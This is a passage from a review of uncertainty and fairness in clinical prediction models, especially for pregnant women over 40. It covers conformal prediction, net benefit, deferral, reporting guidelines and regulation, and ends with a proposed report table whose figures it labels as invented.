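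The search can miss a small group at the end of a range. Suppose a model gives everyone in the constructed cohort a 5% risk, but the true risk for women in their forties is 9%. These women account for 2.5% of the predicted complications and 4.5% of the actual ones. The gap is 2 percentage points, and chance would often produce a larger one in the middle of the age range. A direct check of the observed-to-expected ratio for women in their forties would detect the error about three times in four. Researchers should therefore still name the groups they already have reason to worry about and check them directly.

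Neher and Wolfson also address a problem that affects any check of a model already in use. If doctors give aspirin to women with a high predicted risk of pre-eclampsia, and the aspirin works, fewer of these women will develop the disorder. The model will then seem to overstate their risk, even if it correctly predicted their risk without aspirin. To correct for this, the researchers estimate each treated patient's outcome without treatment, which requires good data on who received the treatment and why.

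Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, use data from other patients to help assess groups that are too small to assess alone. They first calculate the proportion of patients the model misses among all those with the outcome. To estimate this proportion for one group, they multiply it by the group's share of missed patients divided by its share of all patients with the outcome. Records without outcomes can help to estimate how common the group is among patients with particular characteristics. In simulations, the method gave usable estimates where the older method sometimes had too few patients to produce any.

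This method requires the extra assumption that belonging to the group provides no information about the outcome once the other recorded characteristics are known. In the kidney injury example, the model without ethnicity made the same assumption about Asian patients. Wastvedt and colleagues report simulations in which their estimates were still reliable when the assumption was false, but a check that relies on this assumption could still understate the difference it is meant to find.

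### Sets of outcomes with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which several of the imaging studies used, offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being right. In its common "split" form, it has four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration sample of patients whose data did not go into the model.
2. Give each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened.
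3. Find the cut-off that 90% of the scores do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the size of the sample.
4. For a new patient, score each possible outcome in the same way and include in her set every outcome that does not exceed the cut-off.

The set will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new patients come from the same population as the calibration sample. A poor model gives larger or less informative sets, but they still meet the 90% target.

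The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome 55% of the time for a group that makes up 2.5% of patients, and 91% of the time for everyone else. The overall coverage is then 0.975 × 0.91 + 0.025 × 0.55, or about 90%. Among 1,000 patients, the sets would be wrong for about 88 of the 975 in the majority and 11 of the 25 in the small group.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), by Vladimir Vovk, describes versions of conformal prediction that control coverage within categories. The general form is called Mondrian conformal prediction. It divides patients into groups and calculates a separate cut-off from each group's scores, so that every group gets the 90% guarantee (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposes such "equalized coverage" as a form of fair treatment.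 Groups that the model predicts badly get larger sets, which show how uncertain its predictions are for them.

For a rare outcome, equal coverage across age groups is too easy to achieve. If a model gives every woman a 5% risk of a complication, every prediction set will contain only "no complication". These sets are correct for 95% of women in each age group, which exceeds the 90% target, but they miss every complication. Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome, which guarantees 90% coverage both among women who have the complication and among those who don't. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) finds that equal coverage between groups and equal coverage among people with the same outcome are generally incompatible, so developers may have to choose between them.

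Researchers can also calculate a separate cut-off for each combination of age group and outcome, but this takes more data. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration patients in each combination, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every outcome. If a complication affects 5% of women in their forties, researchers would need about 180 women in that age group to find nine cases, which means about 7,100 pregnancies across all ages. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration samples. With nine patients, one sample in 20 would give a true coverage below 72%.

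The simple method also requires groups that do not overlap, but a 42-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least two groups of interest. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) discusses methods for overlapping groups. It also notes that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful sets with the right coverage for every possible kind of patient.

The study of preterm birth shows that prediction sets can meet their coverage target and still provide little information. The researchers used separate cut-offs for preterm and term births, and 89.7% of their sets contained the true outcome, almost exactly the 90% target. But 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes and so could not be wrong. Only 62.4% of the sets with a single outcome were correct, although predicting a term birth for everyone would have been right for 87% of the 300 recordings. A model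 with no information would do about as well. It would reach 90% coverage with about 80% of its sets containing both outcomes and half of the rest correct. The cut-off for preterm births was also uncertain, because the researchers could use only some of the 38 preterm cases to set it.

A doctor also learns little about a woman's risk from a set that contains both "preterm" and "term". With separate cut-offs for the two outcomes, the method leaves out "preterm" when the predicted risk is low enough and "term" when it is high enough. Every woman in between gets the same set, so a doctor might be unable to tell a woman with a risk of 5% from one with a risk of 30%, which matters when comparing risk with a treatment threshold. The size of the set doesn't show how well the data support either risk, because a woman whose risk is known to be exactly 30% could still get a set with both outcomes. *With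 Malice Towards None* suggests collecting more data when one group's ranges are wider than another's, but more patients alone would not narrow this woman's set.

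## What unequal uncertainty means for decisions and fairness

In the constructed cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, women in their twenties and women in their forties have the same estimated risk of 5%. With separate age bands, the interval runs from 4.4% to 5.6% for the younger women and from 2.9% to 8.5% for the older women. Suppose doctors offer a preventive treatment when the risk is 6% or higher. They have to decide now whether to offer it to women in each group, and statisticians disagree about whether the difference in evidence should affect the decision.

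### Acting on the best estimate

In *Decision curve analysis* (2023), Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues argue that decision-makers should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Their example is a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. Past journeys suggest a 70% chance of arriving in time on one bus and 67% on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the bus with the higher estimate, because waiting for better data would mean missing the train.

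Vickers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between using a prediction model and treating everyone or no one. They compare these options by their net benefit:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

N is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold for treatment. TP is the number of true positives, who are treated and would have had the outcome, and FP is the number of false positives, who are treated unnecessarily. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, use a 2% threshold to explain the weight t/(1 − t). Someone who is undecided about treatment at that risk thinks a 2% chance of benefit makes up for a 98% chance of needless harm, so they consider the benefit of treating one true positive equal to the harm of treating 49 false positives.

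Vickers and colleagues imagine a test of a prostate cancer model in 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for a biopsy in every man. This difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.058). At a threshold of 7.5%, a study would need about 12,000 men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. Doctors who waited for that result would carry out many unnecessary biopsies. Vickers and colleagues argue that uncertainty should only guide decisions about further research.

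### A risk that crosses the threshold

Even someone who accepts this argument can't ignore uncertainty completely, because expected utility depends on the average of all the plausible risks. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. A logistic regression estimates his risk at 0.051, so he should have the biopsy, but the average of his bootstrap predictions is 0.047, which is too low to justify one.

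The direction of this change depends on the method. If the uncertainty in his log-odds were symmetrical around the original prediction, as in the variance formula, his average risk would be slightly above 0.051 and he would still choose the biopsy. But the median of his bootstrap predictions is 0.043, so most of the rebuilt models gave him a lower risk than the original did. This is probably because models refitted to bootstrap samples tend to overfit, which makes low risks lower still. However, either choice has small consequences when the decision is this close. If 1,000 men with a risk of 0.047 all had biopsies, the net loss would be equivalent to only about three detected cancers.

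Riley and colleagues also want developers to show uncertainty because guideline committees and regulators have to judge whether a model is good enough to endorse. One model, built from data on 500 heart attack patients, estimated a patient's risk of death at 0.24, with an uncertainty interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A committee that saw only the 0.24 could not tell how weak the evidence was. Vickers and colleagues partly agree, since they expect good statistical evidence for a model before anyone calculates its net benefit.

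The two sides differ most when a decision can wait or is hard to reverse. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the choice to adopt a model is independent of the choice to do more research only if people are neutral about risk and abandoning the model later costs nothing. In practice, patients and doctors tend to avoid risk, and hospitals spend money building a model into their record systems. A doctor may also be able to get more information before treating. According to *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), an uncertain result can prompt a clinician to repeat a measurement or take a more accurate one. A second blood pressure reading helps when the measurement is the source of the uncertainty, but not when the source is a shortage of women over 40 in the development sample.

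### Where more data would be worth most

Sadatsafavi and colleagues measure how much net benefit is lost because the data are limited. They built a model from 1,000 of the GUSTO-I heart attack patients and used a treatment threshold of 2%. Compared with treating everyone, the model increased net benefit by 0.0006, while a model with the correct risks would have increased it by 0.0011. Nearly half of the possible gain was therefore lost because the data were limited. With all 40,830 patients, the loss was negligible. Vickers and Sadatsafavi later extended these methods to external validation in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (2025).

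The same calculation can show which age group most needs further research. In the constructed cohort, the average risk is below the 6% threshold in every age band, so for now the best decision is to treat no one. Knowing the exact risk would be worth about three extra true positives per 1,000 women in their forties, after subtracting the harm of false positives. For women in their twenties it would be worth almost nothing, because their risk is almost certainly below 6%. Women in their forties make up only 2.5% of the cohort but account for more than half of the total value of better information. Unequal uncertainty can therefore be a strong reason to study one group, even when it doesn't change how anyone in that group is treated today.

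### Telling patients

Patients who have worked with Riley and colleagues generally want to know how uncertain their own prediction is. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant who gave a 70% chance of survival, and now wonders how reliable that figure was. An interval might have led to a different treatment, and would have let the family weigh its benefits against its side effects. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the information, especially if only one treatment was available. People who join such groups may be more interested in the evidence than most patients.

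Intervals are hard to explain because a risk already expresses uncertainty. A patient has to understand that 30 in 100 similar people will die within five years, and then that the 30 might really be 20 or 40. Guidance on patient decision aids warns that this second kind of uncertainty can be distressing and that nobody yet knows the best way to convey it. Riley and colleagues therefore don't recommend telling every patient about it by default.

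The same interval can also affect one patient's decision and not another's. Riley and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might decide that even a 10% risk is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 has more to gain from early treatment, so the possibility of a 10% risk might lead him to ask for more tests.

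A misleading interval can be worse than no interval. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* warns that clinicians will be too confident if a range labelled 95% has only an 80% chance of containing the true value. In the constructed cohort, when the true risk for women in their forties was 9%, the straight-line model's interval excluded it. A doctor who gave these women that interval would make them more confident in a wrong answer.

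### Is unequal uncertainty unfair?

Riley and colleagues treat uncertainty as part of a fairness check. They cite a model of which cancer patients will need urgent hospital care after starting chemotherapy, whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. The argument that such a difference is unfair has three premises:

1. Patients in the group get less reliable advice.
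2. The reason is that the data include too few of them.
3. Researchers could have included more.

A wider interval doesn't always mean less reliable advice. For example, the foot ulcer patients with the widest interval are still clearly above the threshold for preventive treatment. But advice is less reliable for women in their forties in the constructed cohort, whose probability of being misclassified at a 6% threshold is about 25%, compared with 0.1% for women in their twenties.

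Differences between groups can also have causes other than a shortage of data. Some are aleatoric. IVF outcomes, for example, are less predictable for women of 30 than for women of 40, and recruiting more patients would not change that. Other differences come from what the developers chose to predict. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a US algorithm that used the cost of people's healthcare as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally ill White patients. More data on Black patients would have made the algorithm's estimates more precise without correcting this error.

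Missing data sometimes lead to a systematic error instead of a wide interval. Chakradeo and colleagues discuss Denmark's fetal growth charts, which are based on Scandinavian pregnancies. Babies of Southeast Asian descent are often naturally smaller, so doctors may wrongly classify them as too small and order extra tests. The second premise is true here, and growth charts for each population could correct the problem.

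Whether researchers could have included more patients depends on the group. National registers contain thousands of pregnancies in women in their forties, so a study can deliberately select more of them. For women aged 50 or more, there may be no practical way to do this. The US stillbirth records include 339 of them in two years. At that rate, ten years of national records would include about 1,700 and, at the average risk, only two or three stillbirths. Researchers can hardly be blamed for this shortage, but they are responsible for disclosing it.

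Even when all three premises are true, equal uncertainty is a poor goal in itself. Developers could achieve it in the constructed cohort by keeping only 253 women from each age band. Everyone would then have the same wide interval, and women in their forties would gain nothing. Philosophers call this "levelling down". Recruiting 2,500 women from each band would make the intervals just as equal, but would also give the older women much more precise estimates. A better complaint on behalf of women over 40 is that researchers could have given them better predictions at a reasonable cost but did not.

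### When the model abstains

Some developers withhold uncertain predictions and leave those patients to a doctor's judgement, which is known as deferral, abstention or selective classification. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that this creates two separate decision processes, one with the model and one without it. If a group's predictions are more uncertain, more of its members will go through the process without the model, where they may wait longer and depend more on who happens to review their case.

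Which patients get no prediction depends on how developers measure uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use the entropy of the predicted risk, which is highest at 50%. Suppose an IVF clinic withheld every prediction with an entropy above 0.9 bits, meaning any predicted chance of a live birth between about 32% and 68%. The 30-year-old with a 41% chance would get no prediction, while the 40-year-old with a 14% chance would get one, even though women of 30 are closer to the average age in the data. In the constructed cohort, this rule would treat women in their twenties and forties identically, because both groups have a risk of 5%. A rule that withheld predictions whose interval included the 6% threshold would send every woman in her forties to a doctor and no one in her twenties.

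### Abstaining can widen the gap

Deferral usually improves average accuracy on the remaining cases, but some groups may benefit less. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested deferral on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays where the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect tubes and other devices instead. It then performs poorly on patients who have fluid but no device, many of whom may be undiagnosed and untreated.

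As the network abstained more often, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy for the patients with fluid but no device sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. In a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a dataset of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell steadily.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence in a prediction, counted as negative if the prediction is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. In a group where the model is often wrong, many of the remaining cases are confident mistakes. The table shows three hypothetical groups whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1.

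| Accuracy with no abstention | Share of cases still predicted | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The first two groups both improve, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 25 percentage points. The third group gets worse. Jones and colleagues prove that this happens to any group with margins of this shape and an accuracy below 50%. The model applies the same confidence cut-off to all three groups, but it abstains more often in the two groups it predicts less well.

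The researchers chose datasets in which models were already known to rely on misleading clues, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. They also defined the groups partly by the true answer, so for patients with fluid but no device, "accuracy" means the share of cases the model detects. The same problem is likely with rare complications of pregnancy. A model that gives nearly every woman a low risk will be confidently wrong about most of those who have the complication. Abstaining on uncertain cases won't help these women.

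Training the network to do as well as possible for the group where it performs worst largely solved the problem in these datasets. With this training, accuracy improved in every group as the network abstained more often. But developers need to know which group each patient belongs to, and the training doesn't always close the accuracy gaps between groups. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023), a study of skin images, the training cut the gap between two patient groups from 21 to 3 percentage points for vascular lesions, but only from 8.6 to 8.1 points for melanoma.

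### What deferral costs

Deferral also creates work for doctors. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* tested a model that uses eye scans to identify which patients need an injection. The model deferred 89 of 412 examinations, including 36 of the 61 it got wrong. Accuracy was 92% on the rest and 85% on all 412, but the model still missed about one in six of the patients who needed treatment.

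The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) had to defer a much larger share of cases. To raise its accuracy on images of the digestive tract from 68% to 85%, it had to defer three-quarters of them. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept.

These results are for all patients together. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that standard fairness tests in medical imaging leave out deferral, and that tests of cooperation between doctors and models don't measure fairness, so there is little evidence about which groups gain or lose when a model abstains.

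Deferring to a doctor helps patients only if the doctor's judgement is better than the uncertain prediction. Doctors sometimes see things the model can't, such as frailty. But a doctor who reviews a 42-year-old's case may not have better evidence about her risk than the data from the 253 women in the development sample. In Sweden, Singapore and Chile, existing ways of identifying high-risk pregnancies were only slightly better than chance.

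Human judgement can also be biased. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (2023) used 19 written cases in which the correct care did not depend on the patient's gender or ethnicity, yet clinicians' and chatbots' answers varied with both. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine* (2024) suggests that doctors who rely on rules of thumb may miss a disease in groups where it is less common, such as melanoma in people with darker skin.

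Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show uncertain predictions with a warning, which they call "selective friction". Doctors would still have the information in the prediction and could disagree with it. But the warning could also encourage biased decisions. They cite research outside medicine in which most people who overruled a model did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already advantaged. Their argument concerns lending and criminal justice, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear whether warnings improve decisions. Barreñada and colleagues also think algorithms should inform care and not dictate it, but this works only if doctors know when to distrust a prediction.

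### Net benefit in each group

Comparing intervals or accuracy doesn't show how much a model helps each group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt net benefit for this purpose:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

Here π is the share of the group who would have the outcome without treatment, and λ is the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. Ordinary net benefit is zero for every group when nobody gets treatment, even if one group is much sicker. The term 1 − π accounts for this difference between groups.

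The researchers built models of the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes from the records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, 94% of them White. People with a risk of at least 15% would join a programme of diet and exercise, which prevents 58% of cases. The table gives the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a model that includes ethnicity.

| Ethnicity | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
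| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

A gain of 55 is equivalent to preventing 55 cases of diabetes with no unnecessary referrals. Asian people made up only 2.1% of the data but gained the most, because they had the highest risk. A model without ethnicity underestimated their risk and reduced their benefit by 32 points (95% interval 16 to 49). A group can therefore be poorly represented in the data and still benefit most from the model. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between White and Asian people, but it left both groups worse off.

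Results for the whole population can hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose again that women in their forties in the constructed cohort have a true risk of 9% and the treatment threshold is 6%. The straight-line model estimates their risk at 5.8%, so none of them gets treatment. Treating 1,000 of them would produce 90 true positives and 910 false positives, with each false positive counting as 0.064 of a true positive. Using the model therefore loses a net benefit of about 32 true positives per 1,000 women in this group. Averaged over women of all ages, the loss is only 0.8 per 1,000. The model with separate age bands has a wider interval for women in their forties but leads to the right decision, because it estimates their risk at 9%.

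Helping one group need not harm another unless resources are limited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer screening that offers a scan to people with a six-year risk above 1.5%. Using the model produced a gain of 5.0 per 10,000 people in the most deprived fifth of the population, more than in any other fifth. It selected 4.8% of people for scans. If only 3% could have one, health services would have to choose between the greatest total benefit and more scans for the most deprived people. Prioritising the most deprived fifth could improve their net benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000, but the population average would fall by 0.8. This implies an average loss of about 2 per 10,000 among everyone else.

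The results depend on the chosen thresholds and treatment effects. The researchers used the same values for every group, although their formula allows different values for each. If the diet and exercise programme worked less well for Asian people, for example, their gain would be smaller. The estimates are also less precise for small groups, and the researchers suggest using this uncertainty to decide where more representative data are needed.

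### When a fairness correction misses more babies

*Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) shows how a correction can improve a common measure of fairness and still leave a group worse off. The researchers used records of 191,943 births in Arkansas to predict which babies would weigh less than 2,500 grams, so that the mothers could be offered extra support during pregnancy, such as visits from a community health worker. Their original model was correct for only 51% of Black women, so they tried six ways to make it fairer, including removing race from the model, building a separate model for each group, and giving each group its own risk threshold.

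All six methods raised accuracy for Black women, but five of them reduced sensitivity, so the models missed more low-weight births. Sensitivity fell most, from 0.824 to 0.565, when the original model was used with separate thresholds, which required Black women to have a higher predicted risk than White women before they were offered support. Accuracy rose from 0.508 to 0.735 with that method. None of the methods significantly improved the AUC for any group.

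Accuracy is a misleading target here because 14.3% of Black women's babies had a low birth weight. A model that predicted a normal weight for all of them would be 86% accurate but would identify none of the low-weight babies. Among 1,000 births to Black women, the separate thresholds would avoid about 264 false positives but miss 37 more low-weight babies. That trade is worthwhile only if a woman's risk must exceed about 12% to justify support. The researchers consider support inexpensive and missing a low-weight baby serious, so they recommend keeping the original model. However, that model used insurance claims up to the day of delivery, so it might perform less well early in pregnancy, when support would be most useful.

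The comparison covered only White, Black and Hispanic women, because the researchers required at least 3,080 births from each group in the training data. The original model was also less accurate for Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American women than for White women, but there were too few of them to test whether any of the corrections would help.

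## What should be reported, and what rules require

A hospital can't tell whether a model suits women over 40 unless the developers report how well it performs for them and how uncertain their predicted risks are. Current guidelines and laws cover performance by group in some detail, but they rarely mention the uncertainty of an individual patient's predicted risk.

### Three guidelines

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, lists 27 items that researchers should cover when they publish a prediction study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions to help readers judge the quality of such a study. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, for describing health datasets and using them to build and test models. The table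 lists the main parts that concern subgroups or uncertainty.

| Guideline | Subgroups | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Known health inequalities (3c), differences between demographic groups in the data (20b), performance in key subgroups (23a), recalibration for particular groups (12f) | Confidence intervals for performance, including in subgroups (23a), effect of the study's limitations on statistical uncertainty (26) |
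| PROBAST+AI | Representative participants (1.3), predictors and outcomes assessed similarly for everyone (2.1, 3.2) | Reasonable sample size for development (4.1) and for evaluation (4.2) |
| STANDING Together | Groups at risk named in advance (2.2a), under-representation (2.2b), performance in each group (2.2d) | Confidence intervals for each group's performance (explanation of 2.2d), differences between groups in measurement uncertainty (1.3d) |

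Item 23a of TRIPOD+AI is the most useful for comparing age groups. A study that follows it would give, for example, the AUC for women over 40 with its confidence interval. But no item in the checklist calls for an interval around an individual's predicted risk. Item 22 covers the full model, which lets readers calculate a woman's risk but not its uncertainty. To calculate the uncertainty for a logistic regression, they would also need the variances and covariances of the coefficients. For ten coefficients there are only 55 of these, so developers could easily add them to an appendix.

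Researchers can also follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist but reveal little about small groups. Item 21 covers the number of patients and events in each analysis but doesn't mention subgroups, so a paper can give the total number of events without the number among women over 40. Chakradeo and colleagues describe reporting on fairness as mandatory under TRIPOD+AI, but this slightly overstates the requirement, because Item 14 asks researchers to describe any approaches they used to address fairness and doesn't require them to have used one.

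PROBAST+AI's questions about sample size concern the study as a whole, and none of its 34 questions mentions performance in subgroups. The Nanning IVF study, for example, had an ample test set overall but only 28 births among women over 40. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in the estimated performance, from imprecision, which comes from a small evaluation sample. A model's accuracy in a small group can therefore be uncertain even when the study has a low risk of bias.

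STANDING Together covers patient groups more fully than the other two checklists. Alderman and colleagues give extremes of age as an example of a risk factor that applies everywhere, and they include pregnancy among the characteristics that may matter. They want developers to choose the groups before testing, then look for problems in other groups as well. Recommendation 1.3d also covers the possibility that a measurement may be less precise in one group than in another, a source of uncertainty that the other two checklists don't explicitly mention. The intervals recommended in STANDING Together are for a model's performance, not for a patient's risk.

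All three are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator adopts them. Alderman and colleagues accept that developers can't always meet every recommendation, and ask them to document and explain any they don't meet.

### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on devices that use AI. According to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers are now expected to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device after sale. But the guidance is still a draft, and FDA's list of planned documents puts the final version on its B-list, for lower-priority topics. Even final FDA guidance is a recommendation and doesn't bind manufacturers as a regulation does.

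Hospitals and clinics that receive federal money also have duties under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits them from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers prediction models. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

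Age is on the list, so a clinic that uses maternal age to predict pre-eclampsia has to consider whether the model could discriminate by age. The regulation doesn't forbid using age or require the clinic to check any particular measure of performance. It also does little to prevent the problem in the kidney injury example, because the duty to identify tools depends on the model's inputs, and that model left ethnicity out.

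A third US rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers electronic health records. Since January 2025, it has required companies that sell certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including measures of validity and fairness and how the developers monitor both. Developers choose the measures, and the rule does not require intervals for individual predictions. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so hospitals can't rely on having this information in the long term.

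### European Union

EU law regulates many clinical prediction models both as medical devices and as AI systems. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher (Annex VIII, rule 11), so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer has to specify the intended patients, provide clinical evidence and monitor the device afterwards. These duties already apply, but the regulation prescribes no standard analysis by age or ethnicity.

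The AI Act is more specific about groups. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that need such an independent assessment. Article 10 requires their data to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by reporting an AUC for each age band, without giving an interval around any woman's predicted risk.

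None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for medical devices could change further, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that these duties no longer apply directly to such devices.

### What studies report in practice

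Researchers who want to compare groups have too many measures to choose from, and few are suitable. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Only 19 of the measures were designed for health care.

An earlier version, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), covers one fewer study and one fewer measure but gives more detail. Of its 62 measures, 33 depend on a risk threshold, five compare calibration, and only one, subgroup net benefit, assesses the value of the resulting decisions. Most come without confidence intervals, although the groups being compared often differ greatly in size. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs between subgroups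 and looking at a calibration plot for each. They advise against comparing overall accuracy, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm equally.

These figures describe the measures that exist, not how often researchers use them. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found about 270 uses of group fairness measures, of which most compared accuracy or error rates between groups and only nine assessed calibration. This is a serious gap for maternal age, because a model can rank women over 40 well and still underestimate the risk for all of them.

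Outside the fairness literature, even these comparisons are rare. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 influential papers on models for cardiovascular disease and covid-19. None used a fairness measure, although researchers fairly often compared AUCs by sex or race without discussing fairness. The papers date from 2013 to 2023, before TRIPOD+AI, so they can't show whether the new guideline has improved reporting.

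Reporting of pregnancy models is also poor. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the 2019 version of PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI. Many of the studies it reviewed left out calibration, thresholds or safeguards against overlap between development and test data, so PROBAST+AI would mostly have recorded missing information. PROBAST+AI can work in a related field, though, as *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* applied it to models for women who have had gestational diabetes.

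The pregnancy and fertility studies described earlier vary widely in how well they meet item 23a. Fu and colleagues met it for each age band, but the study that used the large Swedish register did not.

Most of these models are not yet in routine care, so there is still time to improve the evidence. *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* (Bashir, Salad and colleagues, 2026) lists nine prediction tasks, from early pre-eclampsia to severe bleeding after birth. The models for most of these tasks are experimental and have had little external validation. A few are in pilot programmes or limited clinical use.

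### A report table for maternal age

The table below is a proposed way to show, for each age band, both how well a model performs and how uncertain its predictions are. None of the three guidelines includes a standard table that does this. The proposed table combines the subgroup results that TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together recommend with the measures of individual uncertainty from earlier chapters. **All its entries are invented.** They describe an imaginary model for a pregnancy complication, with treatment recommended at a risk of 8%.

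| Age | Development: women (events) | Validation: women (events) | Width of 95% interval in percentage points: median / worst | Median effective sample size | Women whose interval crosses 8% | Observed-to-expected ratio (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 3,970 (198) | 1,990 (78) | 2.1 / 17 | 1,500 | 19% | 0.79 (0.63–0.98) | Use with warning |
| 20–29 | 21,100 (844) | 10,550 (430) | 0.9 / 9 | 6,000 | 5% | 1.02 (0.93–1.12) | Use |
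| 30–39 | 13,900 (695) | 6,960 (340) | 1.3 / 12 | 4,000 | 11% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) | Use |
| 40–49 | 1,010 (89) | 500 (52) | 5.3 / 31 | 400 | 53% | 1.18 (0.91–1.53) | Use with warning, collect more data |
| 50 and over | 3 (0) | 1 (0) | Not estimable | Not estimable | Not estimable | Not estimable | Do not use |

(The invented figures are consistent with one another if the predicted log-odds within each band follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.)

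The table lists the number of events as well as the number of women because the number of women alone can be misleading for a rare outcome. These columns also show that the model has no real basis for predictions after age 50. Without the row for women over 50, a doctor could enter an age of 52 and get a normal-looking risk based almost entirely on data from younger women.

A report needs both the median and the worst interval width for each age band, because the median describes a typical woman and the worst describes the woman with the least certain prediction. In the table, at least one woman in her twenties has an interval 9 points wide, much wider than that of a typical woman in her forties. She might have a rare combination of illnesses.

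An interval's width depends partly on the risk itself, so the next column gives the effective sample size, which expresses precision as a number of similar patients. The typical interval is nearly six times as wide for women in their forties as for women in their twenties. The older group's effective sample size is 15 times smaller, which alone makes the interval about four times as wide (the square root of 15). The rest of the difference comes from their higher risk.

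The share of women whose interval crosses the threshold measures how often uncertainty could affect treatment. It is 53% for women in their forties, partly because their typical risk is right at the threshold. Better data would reduce this share but not eliminate it.

All three measures of individual uncertainty assume that the model has the right form. The observed-to-expected ratio, which comes from new patients, can reveal when it doesn't. Developers should also publish a calibration plot for each band with enough events.

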